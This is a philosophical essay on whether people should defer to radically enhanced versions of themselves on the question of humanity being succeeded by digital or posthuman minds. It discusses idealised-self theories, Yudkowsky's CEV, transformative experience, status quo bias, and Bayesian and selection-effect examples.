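In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that people might reach very different values through reflection, even without enhancement. Yudkowsky fears that an AI with goals slightly different from ours could create a worthless future, because goals that agree in everyday cases can lead to very different outcomes when a powerful mind pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith asks why the same reasoning wouldn't apply between humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, after subtracting suffering, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would give a patient painkillers, but with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarian might leave it empty.

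Yudkowsky has proposed that AI should start from what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and had become the people they hoped to be. This gives clear guidance only if those wishes would largely agree. Similar genes and brains might make them agree, but Carlsmith calls convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". So if augmented people disagreed, they might have disagreed without augmentation too.

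Carlsmith then applies the argument to a single person. If tiny differences in values are disastrous, she should fear her own future self, whose values may change after she reads a book or falls in love. She could trust only her present self to rule. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and questions the assumptions behind it. He thinks many people would create a future far better than worthless, even if they had that much power.

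If a woman's enhanced self disagrees with her, that doesn't by itself show that the enhancement damaged her values. We would also need to know how much her views would have changed without it. If a century of ordinary reflection would have left her agreeing with her younger self on 60% of questions, an enhancement that left her at 58% might have made little difference, unless the extra changes were about the things that mattered most.

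Carlsmith points out that people have never needed identical values to live together. They have also relied on checks and balances to keep anyone from gaining absolute power. One commenter adds that if every powerful being with different values made our lives worse, ordinary population growth should alarm us, and it generally doesn't. But Carlsmith warns that a balance of power does little to help people who have almost no power. Value drift among the deliberators would be less dangerous if people with different upgrades, or none, had enough power to stop them.

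## Why should anyone defer to an enhanced version of themselves?

Even if unenhanced people keep enough power to stop the enhanced deliberators, they still have to decide when to defer to them. One argument for deferring starts from the theory that what is good for a person is whatever her idealised self would want for her. Her idealised self is who she would be with more knowledge, better reasoning or better character. If a clinic could turn her into someone close to that ideal, she would seem to have an excellent reason to accept her enhanced self's verdict.

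### What an idealised self would want

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants wouldn't benefit her, but it would be strange to conclude that her good has nothing to do with what she wants. According to full-information theories, her good depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Part of the appeal of these theories, according to *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995), is that if a person's good depends on her own motives, it is easy to see why she should take an interest in it.

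A fully informed version of a man might long to work on a hard problem in mathematics, but that is little evidence of what is good for the ordinary man, who may hate mathematics. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the ordinary man to want, given the ordinary man's situation. The informed self acts as an adviser, and the ordinary man doesn't have to share his desires.

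Some philosophers extend the idea to everything a person should value, including how she should treat others. Carlsmith describes a man about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the same money would probably save several lives, and he would give it away if he imagined those lives vividly. In another example, a woman passionately supports a cause but would drop it if she realised she was only trying to impress a friend. Both can be wrong about what to value, even if there are no moral facts outside people's minds.

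These theories are about an imaginary person. A real woman enhanced by a clinic might know far more than the original woman and still be far from ideal, or she might be worse in some respect that nobody measured. So someone could accept the original woman's idealised self as an authority and still doubt that the enhanced woman was much like it.

### Yudkowsky's formula

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) set out in full his proposal that AI should follow humanity's idealised wishes. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The full formula specifies four conditions for working out what we would wish and four rules for using the answer.

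| Clause | What it adds |
|---|---|
| If we knew more | It corrects mistakes of fact, such as Fred's about the boxes. |
| If we thought faster | It includes conclusions we would reach with more time or more intelligence. |
| If we were more the people we wished we were | It leaves out motives we reject, such as a hatred that Fred hopes to outgrow. |
| If we had grown up farther together | It includes what people would learn from one another, since nobody develops alone. |
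| Where the extrapolation converges | If our wishes depend on choices we haven't made yet, the AI leaves the options open. |
| Where our wishes cohere | The AI acts where people agree, and it considers how strongly they feel as well as how many they are. |
| Extrapolated as we wish | It counts only the desires we would want it to count. |
| Interpreted as we wish | It allows the process to rewrite or replace itself if we would want that. |

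"Thought faster" covers having more neurons, so the formula includes enhancement, but only in the AI's predictions. Nobody has to visit a clinic first.

Yudkowsky realised that people might not recognise their extrapolated wishes. He used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain such a wish to the person as she is now. She would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as she heard it, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He suggested that distance should weaken advice to do something much more than advice against doing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That might not be a good reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it would probably be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

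Applied to succession, the rule would give some authority to an incomprehensible adviser's advice to wait, but would require a much better explanation for advice to hand over the future. Yudkowsky doesn't discuss this case, and later in the same paper he moved such rules out of the core of his design because they might make it too hard to improve. But the different treatment makes sense here, because waiting usually leaves people free to act later, while a completed handover might be irreversible.

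His rule for ordinary people is stricter. Someone who claims to know what Fred really wants shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily accept, because people are bad at these predictions and too eager to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Enhanced deliberators would presumably predict better, but they might be just as eager to interfere. (Whether a whole electorate should defer to them is a separate question.)

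### A brain the size of a galaxy

No human brain could hold all the facts that might be relevant to what someone should value. Carlsmith therefore imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which could hold them all, and calls him galaxy Joe.

Galaxy Joe shows the ordinary Joe his ideal world, where extremely complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny machines that look like mirrors. The machines compute something that no human has a concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, and also like abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, Galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, which he can see the point of. Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

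Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe, his enhanced self, if he went through the same process. But this kind of approval, known as self-ratification, proves little, because enough rewiring could also make him happy to eat bricks.

Galaxy Joe may be right, but ordinary Joe can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something wonderful or lost touch with everything ordinary Joe cares about. If humanity followed Galaxy Joe's advice everywhere, its successors would be machines that may not be conscious.

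One solution is for Galaxy Joe to recommend only what he can explain to Joe. It may be irrational for Joe to start wanting something when he can't grasp any reason for it, and a sensible adviser wouldn't want him to be irrational. This limit protects Joe, but it removes much of the reason for having a galaxy-sized adviser, which was to learn about things that ordinary people can't understand.

### Which improvements count?

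More information may not resolve a conflict between someone's moral beliefs, even though it seems like an improvement nobody could object to. Suppose a man believes he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, but also believes he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He sees no important difference between the two cases, and he isn't missing any facts. Which belief he should give up depends on how much weight he gives to consistency and to each of his intuitions, and further facts may not settle those weights.

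Even a perfectly informed mind might have no authority over the creature it came from. A man deciding whether to have his old dog put down wouldn't feel bound by what the dog would say if it had a galaxy-sized brain. Carlsmith asks why humans should be different. One answer is that many people want to understand more and be guided by what they learn, while dogs don't. But if that is the reason to defer, the enhanced self gets its authority from what the person wants now.

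Letting everyone choose their own improvements has two problems. First, people are often torn about what kind of person to become. Telling them to use the best method doesn't help, just as it doesn't help to tell a committee that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Second, people can choose badly. Someone might prefer a process that shields her from all unwelcome evidence, and it would be odd if that preference made her ignorance ideal.

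We can't say that a wiser version of her wouldn't choose that process without already knowing what would make her wiser. More checks don't help much either. If ten copies of her thought about each step for a thousand years, we could still ask what a hundred copies would have said after a million years.

### The same experiences in a different order

Two copies of the same person could also have the same experiences in a different order and reach different verdicts. Suppose a deliberator's support for keeping the future human is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. A year spent nursing her dying father pulls her towards 100, and a year spent among happy digital people pulls her towards 0. She also becomes more set in her views over time, so whichever year comes first moves her half of the remaining distance, and the other moves her only a quarter.

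| Order | After the first year | After the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Father, then digital people | 75 | about 56 |
| Digital people, then father | 25 | about 44 |

If she votes against succession whenever her score is above 50, her vote depends on the order. The numbers are invented, but order matters in ordinary life too. Meeting one person before another can change someone's career, friends and politics.

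Carlsmith allows that the choice of idealisation procedure may not matter much in the end. Very different procedures might lead to similar values, and even if they didn't, the idealised selves they produced might agree on what to avoid. Hardly any of his plausible idealised selves, for example, would want him to spend his life eating bricks. A warning shared by advisers who had improved in very different ways would be a better reason to listen than one adviser's certainty. But if the advisers split evenly over whether humanity should have successors, their advice wouldn't help much.

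### Insight or manipulation?

Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now thinks that reading it would corrupt her, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. It isn't clear whether the ideal version of her has read the book.

Pleasure raises the same problem. A machine might produce bliss so intense that almost everyone who tries it decides that using it is the best thing in life. They may have discovered how good the experience is, or the machine may just have given them an addiction they welcome. We would have the same doubt about an enhanced deliberator who returned from a digital paradise convinced that everyone should move there.

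One test of a change in belief is whether the same method would have worked for any conclusion. If an orator could have convinced someone of the opposite just as easily, her new belief probably doesn't reflect a good argument. But this test would also count against loving her home town, since she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there. And it wouldn't catch a novel that can turn people into egoists but not into anything else.

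We can often check a belief about the world against the facts. A speaker who convinces his audience that two plus two is five has misled them, however well he spoke. If there are no facts about what is valuable, we can't check conclusions about value this way, and we have to judge the method used to reach them without knowing the right answer.

### Sobel and Rosati on fully informed selves

Before anyone applied these theories to AI, Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that a fully informed self is a poor judge of ordinary lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach "unworkable". To compare the lives open to someone, her adviser has to know what each would be like from the inside. One might be the life of an Amish woman who has never known any other. An adviser who has already experienced hundreds of modern lives can't find out what that life is like,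 because part of the experience is not knowing the alternatives.

The adviser could forget each life before trying the next, but at the end she would still have to remember what she had learned from them all to compare them. Her judgement could depend on which memories came back first, or on her personality at the time. More fundamentally, Sobel argues that our limitations help shape how we value things, so removing them may also remove the ability to appreciate what we appreciate.

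Rosati made a related objection in 1995. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Full information might change someone so much that her original self would have no reason to accept her advice. Rosati also doubted that anyone could fully understand every possible life from a single point of view, since people with different characters experience the same events differently.

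In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends the theory against part of this criticism. Rosati argued that the theory ties a person too closely to her current motives, which may conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are themselves among her motives, so an informed self can take them into account. This helps someone who hopes to become kinder, but not someone trying to recognise her ideals in an adviser whose thoughts she can't follow.

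Sobel's most troubling suggestion is that the idealised self might think the ordinary person would be better off dead. Many people say they wouldn't want to go on living after severe brain damage, and an idealised self with vastly greater abilities might feel the same about living a normal human life. Railton asks what the idealised self would want for the ordinary person, but this doesn't solve the problem, because she might want that person's life to end for their own sake.

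If enhanced deliberators looked back on human life as we might look on life after a terrible injury, they could vote to phase humans out and believe they were being kind. They could do this without making a logical error or caring less about people than before.

But enhanced people's judgement of ordinary life could still be unreliable. Healthy people often expect life with a serious disability to be much worse than disabled people say it is, and enhanced people may likewise notice mainly what ordinary people lack. Ordinary people's contentment doesn't prove that judgement wrong either, since most of us would not choose to have severe brain damage even if it left us content.

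The case for deferring also depends on exactly what the enhanced deliberators conclude. A woman who has learned to hear harmonies that nobody else can hear may hate the thought of losing them, but that doesn't mean other people's musical lives aren't worth having, still less that better listeners should replace those people. Evidence that nobody wants to return from an enhanced life would show how much people valued it once they had it, but not that unenhanced lives should end.

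### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks value depends on our attitudes should care about idealised attitudes instead of actual ones. If we want to know the time, we have good reason to rely on someone with an accurate watch and good eyesight, because there is a correct time and those conditions help her find it. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can defend ideal conditions in the same way. But if the idealised self's attitudes determine what is valuable, there is no independent answer for her to find. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealise mainly because our actual desires are so often foolish, and that they have no proper justification for this convenient fix.

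Sobel's example of the bride suggests a reply. She wants the happy marriage she has imagined, but the marriage on offer is different. Telling her the facts lets her react to the real choice. This is a reason to correct factual mistakes even if there is no independent truth about what she should want.

The reply gives much less reason to make her calmer, more empathetic or a thousand times more intelligent. Those changes might help her understand the choice, but they might also change how she responds once she understands it. The reply is therefore strongest for improvements that change her least, such as better information, and weakest for changes as extreme as becoming galaxy Joe.

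### Could posthuman life be good by our own standards?

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) offers a way to judge radical enhancement without first adopting a posthuman's values. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that for most people now alive there are ways of becoming posthuman that could be good for them. He sets aside costs, risks and social effects.

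Bostrom starts with things most people already want. He describes a person who changes gradually, beginning with better health, a sharper memory and more warmth towards loved ones. She watches less television, takes up the saxophone and starts campaigning for political prisoners. At 170 she is still healthy. She talks with her friends in a language that can express thoughts no human could have, and listens to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad background music. Bostrom calls his view a "conservative extension" of traditional values because enhancement would give people more of what they already value.

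He admits that we can imagine only the nearer parts of this future. To cover the rest, he uses David Lewis's theory that something is a value for us if we would be disposed to value it once fully acquainted with it. Someone who loves music but has never heard Bach's Mass in B Minor might already value it in this sense. Posthuman goods could be among our present values in the same way, even if we can't yet understand them.

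Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, replies that people who accept this argument are treating an unknown as a reason. He agrees that people can have reasons to choose something unfamiliar. A man who has never been kite-surfing can decide to try it because he likes flying and taking risks, which are reasons he already understands. He has no such reasons to pursue goods that he has no way of imagining. Vaccari concludes that posthumanity, as a distant goal, gives us no reason to enhance anyone, though particular enhancements may still be worthwhile.

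He also denies that greater abilities reliably lead to better lives. He borrows the example of Cynthia, who is very empathetic and could have been a kind social worker, but uses her empathy to cheat elderly people out of their savings. He also reports Agar's objection that Lewis's theory might imply that we have far too many values. For example, posthumans with a sharper sense of smell might greatly enjoy the scent of dog excrement, but it doesn't follow that we value it now, or that we should alter our children to enjoy it.

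Vaccari's reply works well against the remote posthuman future but less well against the early stages of Bostrom's story, since most people understand why someone would want a better memory. He also goes too far if he means that a good we can't imagine never gives us a reason to act. A girl who was born deaf can't fully imagine music, but the love that hearing people have for it could reasonably influence her decision about a cochlear implant. She can see that they are otherwise much like her and care about many of the same things. The more an adviser differs from us, the less of this kind of evidence we have.

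Even if posthuman life would be good for the people who become posthuman, it doesn't follow that posthumans should replace everyone else. Bostrom's argument is about what could benefit us, and people who are replaced without being enhanced don't get those benefits.

### If there are moral facts, and if there aren't

If there are moral facts, an enhanced self might know more about them, as a cardiologist knows more about hearts. A patient can reasonably follow her cardiologist's advice without understanding it, because she can find out how often the cardiologist's other patients recover. Nobody can check moral advice so directly. We could test enhanced people on mathematics and predictions, but skill at those might not make them good at ethics. Agreement among people who had enhanced themselves separately, in different ways, would be better evidence, as MacAskill hoped. For deference to make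 sense, the enhanced people would also have to be honest and care about the truth they had found.

If there are no moral facts, an enhanced self can still know more about everything else. She might work out whether a certain kind of digital mind is conscious, or how often agreements between humans and AI systems fail. The unenhanced person could defer to her on such questions without also deferring on how much the answers matter. There would be no moral expertise to defer to, so the enhanced self's values would have only as much authority as the unenhanced person chose to give them.

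Carlsmith, who leans towards the view that there are no independent moral facts, ends up treating his idealised selves as possible advisers whom he is free to ignore. A friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self.

Carlsmith finds it easiest to trust advice from an imagined ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see the lives of others vividly, but is not much cleverer than he is. If the ghost could build a civilisation of improved minds, Carlsmith would want to know what they discovered, but he would trust them less as they became harder to understand. This suggests deferring more readily to moderately enhanced people, or to people who have simply learned more, than to radically enhanced ones.

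Deferring to an enhanced self is a risk for someone who isn't sure whether there are moral facts. If there are, she gains from the enhanced self's knowledge. If there are none, she would still care about her children and could lose the future she wanted for them, even if no choice would then be a mistake. She risks little if she has no settled view about succession. But if she already cares deeply that people like her grandchildren should go on living, she needs a better reason to give that up than the possibility that a cleverer version of her would disagree.

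## Does enhancement settle the succession question in advance?

A woman who won't defer to an imagined enhanced self might still be impressed if thousands of real people were enhanced and then agreed that humanity should have successors. How impressed she should be depends on why they agree. They may have found a good argument, but they may also approve of succession because they approve of whatever made them what they are, because they now have more in common with the successors than with her, or because they already liked the idea before they were enhanced.

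### Being glad afterwards

Carlsmith claims in *On the limits of idealized values* that "self-ratification is too cheap". If a process gives someone new values, she will want the world to go the way those values recommend. The process has also added one more person who will work for them, so it was good by her new standards, whatever those are. Even someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might say the experience had shown her what really matters.

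People often decide what to do by predicting what they will later approve of. This often works, but an accurate prediction of later approval doesn't always justify a choice. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work, which seems sensible. A fourteen-year-old girl can predict just as accurately that if she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad she had him, but it doesn't follow that she should have a baby at fourteen.

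Harman does not think love would cloud the young mother's judgement. The mother might accept that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world with her son in it. Before she conceived, the same preference would have been unreasonable, because there was no son to love.

Harman argues against a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change when the believer does. But which preferences are reasonable can depend on whom you love and what sort of person you have become.

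The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would then love a different child. Harman points out that having the baby at fourteen would still be a mistake, even though she would be glad either way. Asking which choice would make her *more* glad doesn't help either, because the worse choice can produce the stronger feeling. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely coping and knows she shouldn't have a fifth child. If she has one anyway, she will find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly pleased at having been prudent.

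Harman's reasoning about working on her paper was good because working was the better choice and she would be glad for that reason. Predicted gladness is usually some evidence for a choice, but she lists several things that can defeat it. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

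Radical enhancement is likely to produce both attachment to the new life and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A woman who has spent a century among digital friends will be glad she met them, and she may be unable to imagine herself as the ordinary woman she would have been. She would then be glad of the enhancement even if it had been a mistake. A historian who is glad she took a memory drug because it helped her finish her book has better grounds for being glad, since finishing the book was already her goal when she took the drug.

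### Choosing to become someone else

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why such a choice is hard to make well even beforehand. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love, which can change someone's plans and the people and activities she prefers.

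People usually make big decisions by imagining how each outcome would feel and choosing the one they like best. Before a transformative experience, they can't imagine the outcome accurately, and they don't know whether to judge it by their present preferences or their future ones. Paul suggests that they decide instead whether they want to discover what the outcome is like, including what they will come to care about.

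That may be a good enough reason for a woman to enhance herself, but it is a much worse reason for others to accept her new preferences as a finding about whether humanity should continue. Sebo and Paul (2019) think the question of how far people should defer to preferences they expect to acquire is especially pressing for effective altruism, the movement in which the long reflection became popular.

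Some philosophers think Paul makes these choices sound too hard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports two replies. People can ask those who have already had the experience, or, as Richard Pettigrew proposes, they can treat the choice like a dispute between several people and look for what is best for their present and future selves together. But if a future self counts for more the longer she lives, an enhanced self who lives for a thousand years could outweigh the woman who is deciding whether to create her.

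Asking others has problems too. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* that a woman can rationally decide whether to become a mother by relying on what mothers tell her. She also discusses the worry that mothers will be unreliable witnesses, because they are glad their children exist and may mistake this gladness for evidence that having children was the better choice. Enhanced people could make the same mistake about enhancement, and then about whether everyone else should give way to people like them.

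### How much is an endorsement worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes it possible to put a number on this. Suppose an unenhanced woman thinks there is a 30% chance that succession would be good. Enhanced deliberators then endorse it. She believes they would do so with probability 95% if succession is good and 90% if it is bad. The new probability that it is good is

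0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31.

Suppose people face this decision in 1,000 cases, and succession would be good in 300 and bad in 700. If the deliberators endorse it in 285 of the good cases and 630 of the bad ones, only 285 of their 915 endorsements are right. That is about 31%, barely above the 30% of all cases in which succession is good. If they endorsed a bad succession only 20% of the time, they would give 140 wrong endorsements instead of 630, and 285 out of 425 would be right, or about 67%.

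| Chance they endorse it if it is good | Chance they endorse it if it is bad | Probability it is good after they endorse it | Probability it is good after they reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 67% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 30% | They never reject it |

The deliberators in the first three rows are equally good at recognising a good succession, but they differ in how often they would approve a bad one. In the third row, a rejection would change the woman's mind much more than an endorsement would, because the rejection would surprise her.

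A large number of enhanced people can make up for their individual bias if their errors are independent. If ten people each had the 95% and 90% chances and made their errors independently, their unanimous endorsement of succession would raise the probability from 30% to about 42%. Unanimous endorsement by a hundred would raise it to about 99%. But if they all had the same treatment, and the treatment is what makes them approve, their errors are not independent, and the hundredth endorsement might add almost nothing to the first.

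The calculation assumes that there is a fact about whether succession is good, and that the deliberators can be right about it. If there are no moral facts, the woman's 30% must mean something else. It could be her estimate of the chance that succession would serve what she cares about now, once she understood what it involved. The deliberators could still be right or wrong about that, but only if they judged by her standards rather than their own new ones.

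### Judging one's own kind

We don't normally let a judge hear a case about a company in which she owns shares. An upload who helps decide whether uploads should succeed humanity is in a similar position. She might gain from the decision or find it easier to sympathise with minds like hers. How far this applies depends on who the proposed successors are. If they are digital minds, a woman with an edited gene for memory has no more in common with them than her unedited sister has.

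An upload could hardly judge fairly whether uploads are conscious. If she thinks and behaves as the original person did, she will say that she is conscious whether or not she is, so her testimony on that point belongs in the bottom row of the table. Yet the answer could determine whether a future full of uploads would be wonderful or empty.

Group loyalty can also lead people to make a bad argument that feels like self-respect. Harman discusses one that some deaf adults make against giving deaf babies cochlear implants, which would let the babies hear. These adults are glad that nobody cured them as babies. They think this preference is reasonable and that everyone else should have the same preference about their case. Because they see nothing special about their case, they conclude that nobody should cure deafness in babies. Many feel that anyone who disagrees is devaluing them.

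Harman answers that a person's character can be a reason to value her as she is, but a baby doesn't yet have the character that a deaf life would give him. She also thinks parents ought to choose the cure, which she admits is controversial, but her answer doesn't depend on it. Posthumans could likewise argue that they are glad to be posthuman, that others should be glad for them, and that their case isn't special, so humanity should become posthuman or make room for those who already are. Harman's answer applies here too, because unenhanced people can value the posthumans who exist without wanting to join them or give way to them, and a posthuman can vote against succession without thinking less of herself.

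A stake in the outcome could also make deliberators hostile to artificial successors. Stocker asks what would happen if humanity could reach the long reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of AI consciousnesses. The philosophers conducting the reflection would then have a strong motive to deny that those minds had mattered, and admitting that they had might be as hard for them as condemning slavery was for Aristotle.

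Unenhanced people are not neutral either, since they would be the ones replaced. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave nobody to decide.

### Who volunteers first?

Enhanced people could be more likely than others to favour succession even if enhancement changed no one's opinions. Suppose 300 of an island's 1,000 people favour leaving it to digital people and 700 are against. Enhancement appeals more to those in favour, so 60% of them volunteer, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 250 volunteers, 180 (72%) then favour succession, compared with 30% of all the islanders.

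| | Favour succession | Oppose it | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced | 180 | 70 | 72% |
| Unenhanced | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| Whole island | 300 | 700 | 30% |

Nobody on the island had changed their mind about succession, but a visitor would find that 72% of the cleverest islanders favoured it, compared with 16% of the rest. She might conclude that cleverer people see the case for it.

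She could avoid that mistake by comparing each volunteer's opinion before and after. But people who volunteer to have their minds altered may be easier to persuade than people who refuse, so a change among the volunteers wouldn't show how the others would have reacted.

The 180 may still be right, and they may have had excellent reasons all along. But their agreement after enhancement would then be no better evidence than their agreement before it, unless enhancement had made them test those reasons harder.

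Some people want enhancement so that humans can keep control of AI. If they volunteered first, selection could instead make the enhanced group more opposed to artificial successors than the rest of the island.

### Growing up changes people too

Defenders of enhancement can point out that all good judges were once children. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) note that children's mental abilities grow enormously and that this eventually changes them deeply, yet we don't think growing up is bad for them. Bostrom and Ord suggest that it might also be good for adults to keep growing intellectually, even if they became rather different people.

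In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) adds that adults regularly make choices that will change their values, such as having children or training as doctors. Most of us want to be somewhat open to such changes, so a person who lets her values develop may be acting on the values she already has.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that changing a judge always disqualifies her. But we object to some kinds of education before some decisions. Harman imagines joining the Army Reserves, which would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and make her value those traits. Suppose a country had to decide whether the army should govern it, and first sent all its voters to a military academy. They would come back fitter, more disciplined and better informed about defence, but people who opposed military rule would still have good reason to complain.

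Blackford acknowledges that the comparison is limited. Someone thinking of becoming a doctor can watch doctors at work and read about their lives, but radical enhancement has no role models yet. Blackford compares choosing it to a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", but with much higher risks. He therefore wants people to start with moderate enhancement and pause along the way to assess how it is going. Once some people had undergone radical enhancement, others could learn from them, though their gladness would have to be interpreted as cautiously as the mothers' was.

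He also warns against giving too much weight to the values people start with. If our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem beneficial, such as the decline of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war. The warning is fair, but those changes helped form the standards by which we approve of them, so our approval is partly circular. War is the more convincing example, because many of our ancestors also did not want to die in one.

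### The bias of staying the same

Refusing enhancement doesn't keep anyone's judgement neutral. Paul observes that people who avoid an experience have still made a choice. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, similarly argues that someone who decides in their early twenties never to risk a life-changing experience will still have become a different person by middle age. A society that had refused enhancement for centuries might come to regard the refusal as part of its character, and would then be no more impartial than posthumans in judging the other group.

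People also tend to favour whatever they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar, then let them swap. The gifts were random, so about half the students should have preferred the other one, but about 90% kept what they had.

A study of Californian electricity customers found something similar. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the reliable service and the cheaper, less reliable one. About 60% of the customers with reliable service and 58% of those with unreliable service preferred to keep what they had. Under 6% of each group chose the service the other group had.

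Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Their test is to ask someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few levels can be like that, so she should explain why the present one is. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

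The test is awkward for anyone who thinks that greater intelligence would in itself spoil the deliberators' verdict. Hardly anyone thinks that making them less intelligent would improve it, so the critic has to explain why present human intelligence happens to be the best level for judging succession.

She could suggest that evolution may already have found the best level, that changing it may be too costly or risky, or that a large change may turn people into somebody else. Bostrom and Ord consider all three explanations and find them inadequate for intelligence. Their answer on evolution is much the same as Bostrom and Sandberg's.

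To deal with the drawbacks of change, Bostrom and Ord imagine a poison in the water supply that causes mild brain damage, and a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel it out. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than ever. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise then, they argue, it would also have been good to raise it if there had been no poison.

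The test works well against a general suspicion of cleverer deliberators, at least when the change is moderate. Bostrom and Ord concede that it gives a less definite answer for very large changes, because a wide range of levels is more likely than a narrow one to include a best point. Someone can consistently favour a moderate increase and oppose a very large one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way to pass it.

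It also works less well for values than for abilities. A father who loves his two daughters equally would refuse both a pill that made him favour the elder and one that made him favour the younger. He can easily explain why he prefers the present balance, since either pill would lead him to treat one of them unfairly. A deliberator could say the same about how much she cares for humans compared with digital minds.

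If there are moral facts, however, she would need some reason to think that evolution and upbringing had given her the right balance.

Even the students with the mugs may not have been irrational, since they might simply have become attached to their mugs. Bostrom and Ord allow for this possibility but set it aside because someone making an ethical judgement should do more than report what she happens to like. But people disagree about whether attachment to humanity is just a liking. Some think that loving something valuable is a good reason to keep it, even when something better is available.

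### Enhancement as a way of keeping things

The philosopher G. A. Cohen held a view of this kind. Danaher's *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* illustrates it with a dog, Fido. Someone offers Fido's owner another dog, Rex, and convinces her that she would have a deeper and more affectionate relationship with Rex, but only if she gives up Fido. Many people would keep Fido. Cohen thought this attitude gave us strong reasons to oppose enhancement.

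Danaher argues that it actually supports enhancement:

1. We ought to keep our present values, even if other sets of values might be better.
2. Giving priority to biomedical enhancement can help us keep them when other technologies threaten them.
3. So we ought to give it priority.

He uses "biomedical enhancement" to mean drugs, implants and other changes to the body, as opposed to machines that do things for us. He describes three threats from those machines.

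- **Work.** A hospital might replace a surgeon with a more precise robot, and she would lose an activity that gave her life much of its meaning. Drugs that steadied her hands and reduced her fatigue might let her continue.
- **Government.** Officials increasingly rely on algorithms that citizens can't understand, and sometimes the officials can't either. Better memory and reasoning, together with education, might help people follow and challenge the decisions.
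- **Personal achievement.** People who let software do everything for them achieve less themselves and may lose their skills. Enhancement might reduce the temptation to rely on it.

If Danaher is right, enhancement could make people less willing to hand over the future to successors. A surgeon who can keep up with the robots has less reason to think they should replace her. So nobody can assume that enhanced deliberators will lean towards succession.

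A conservative might prefer to resist both the machines and the enhancements. Danaher agrees that this would preserve more of what we value but doubts that it is possible, because automation is already part of everyday life and companies profit from it. This objection is strong today but would be weaker in a long reflection, where people would already have managed to put off more tempting things than automated surgery.

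The argument also has its own bias. Its opening premise is that people should keep their present values even if others might be better. Anyone who accepted that before reflecting would already have a strong reason to reject successors who didn't share those values. Danaher suggests choosing enhancements partly for how well they preserve things such as gratitude, empathy and solidarity. If organisers gave deliberators drugs to keep them attached to the present way of life, supporters of succession could fairly complain that the organisers had rigged the result.

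### A likely verdict and a guaranteed one

The islanders' memory pill also made them fonder of novelty, and so more likely to vote for digital successors. But some of them would still have voted against successors who were going to be miserable. An unenhanced listener who knew about the side effect could allow for it, as you would with a friend who recommends nearly every film he sees. His praise is very weak evidence that a film is good, but if he tells you to avoid one, it is probably bad.

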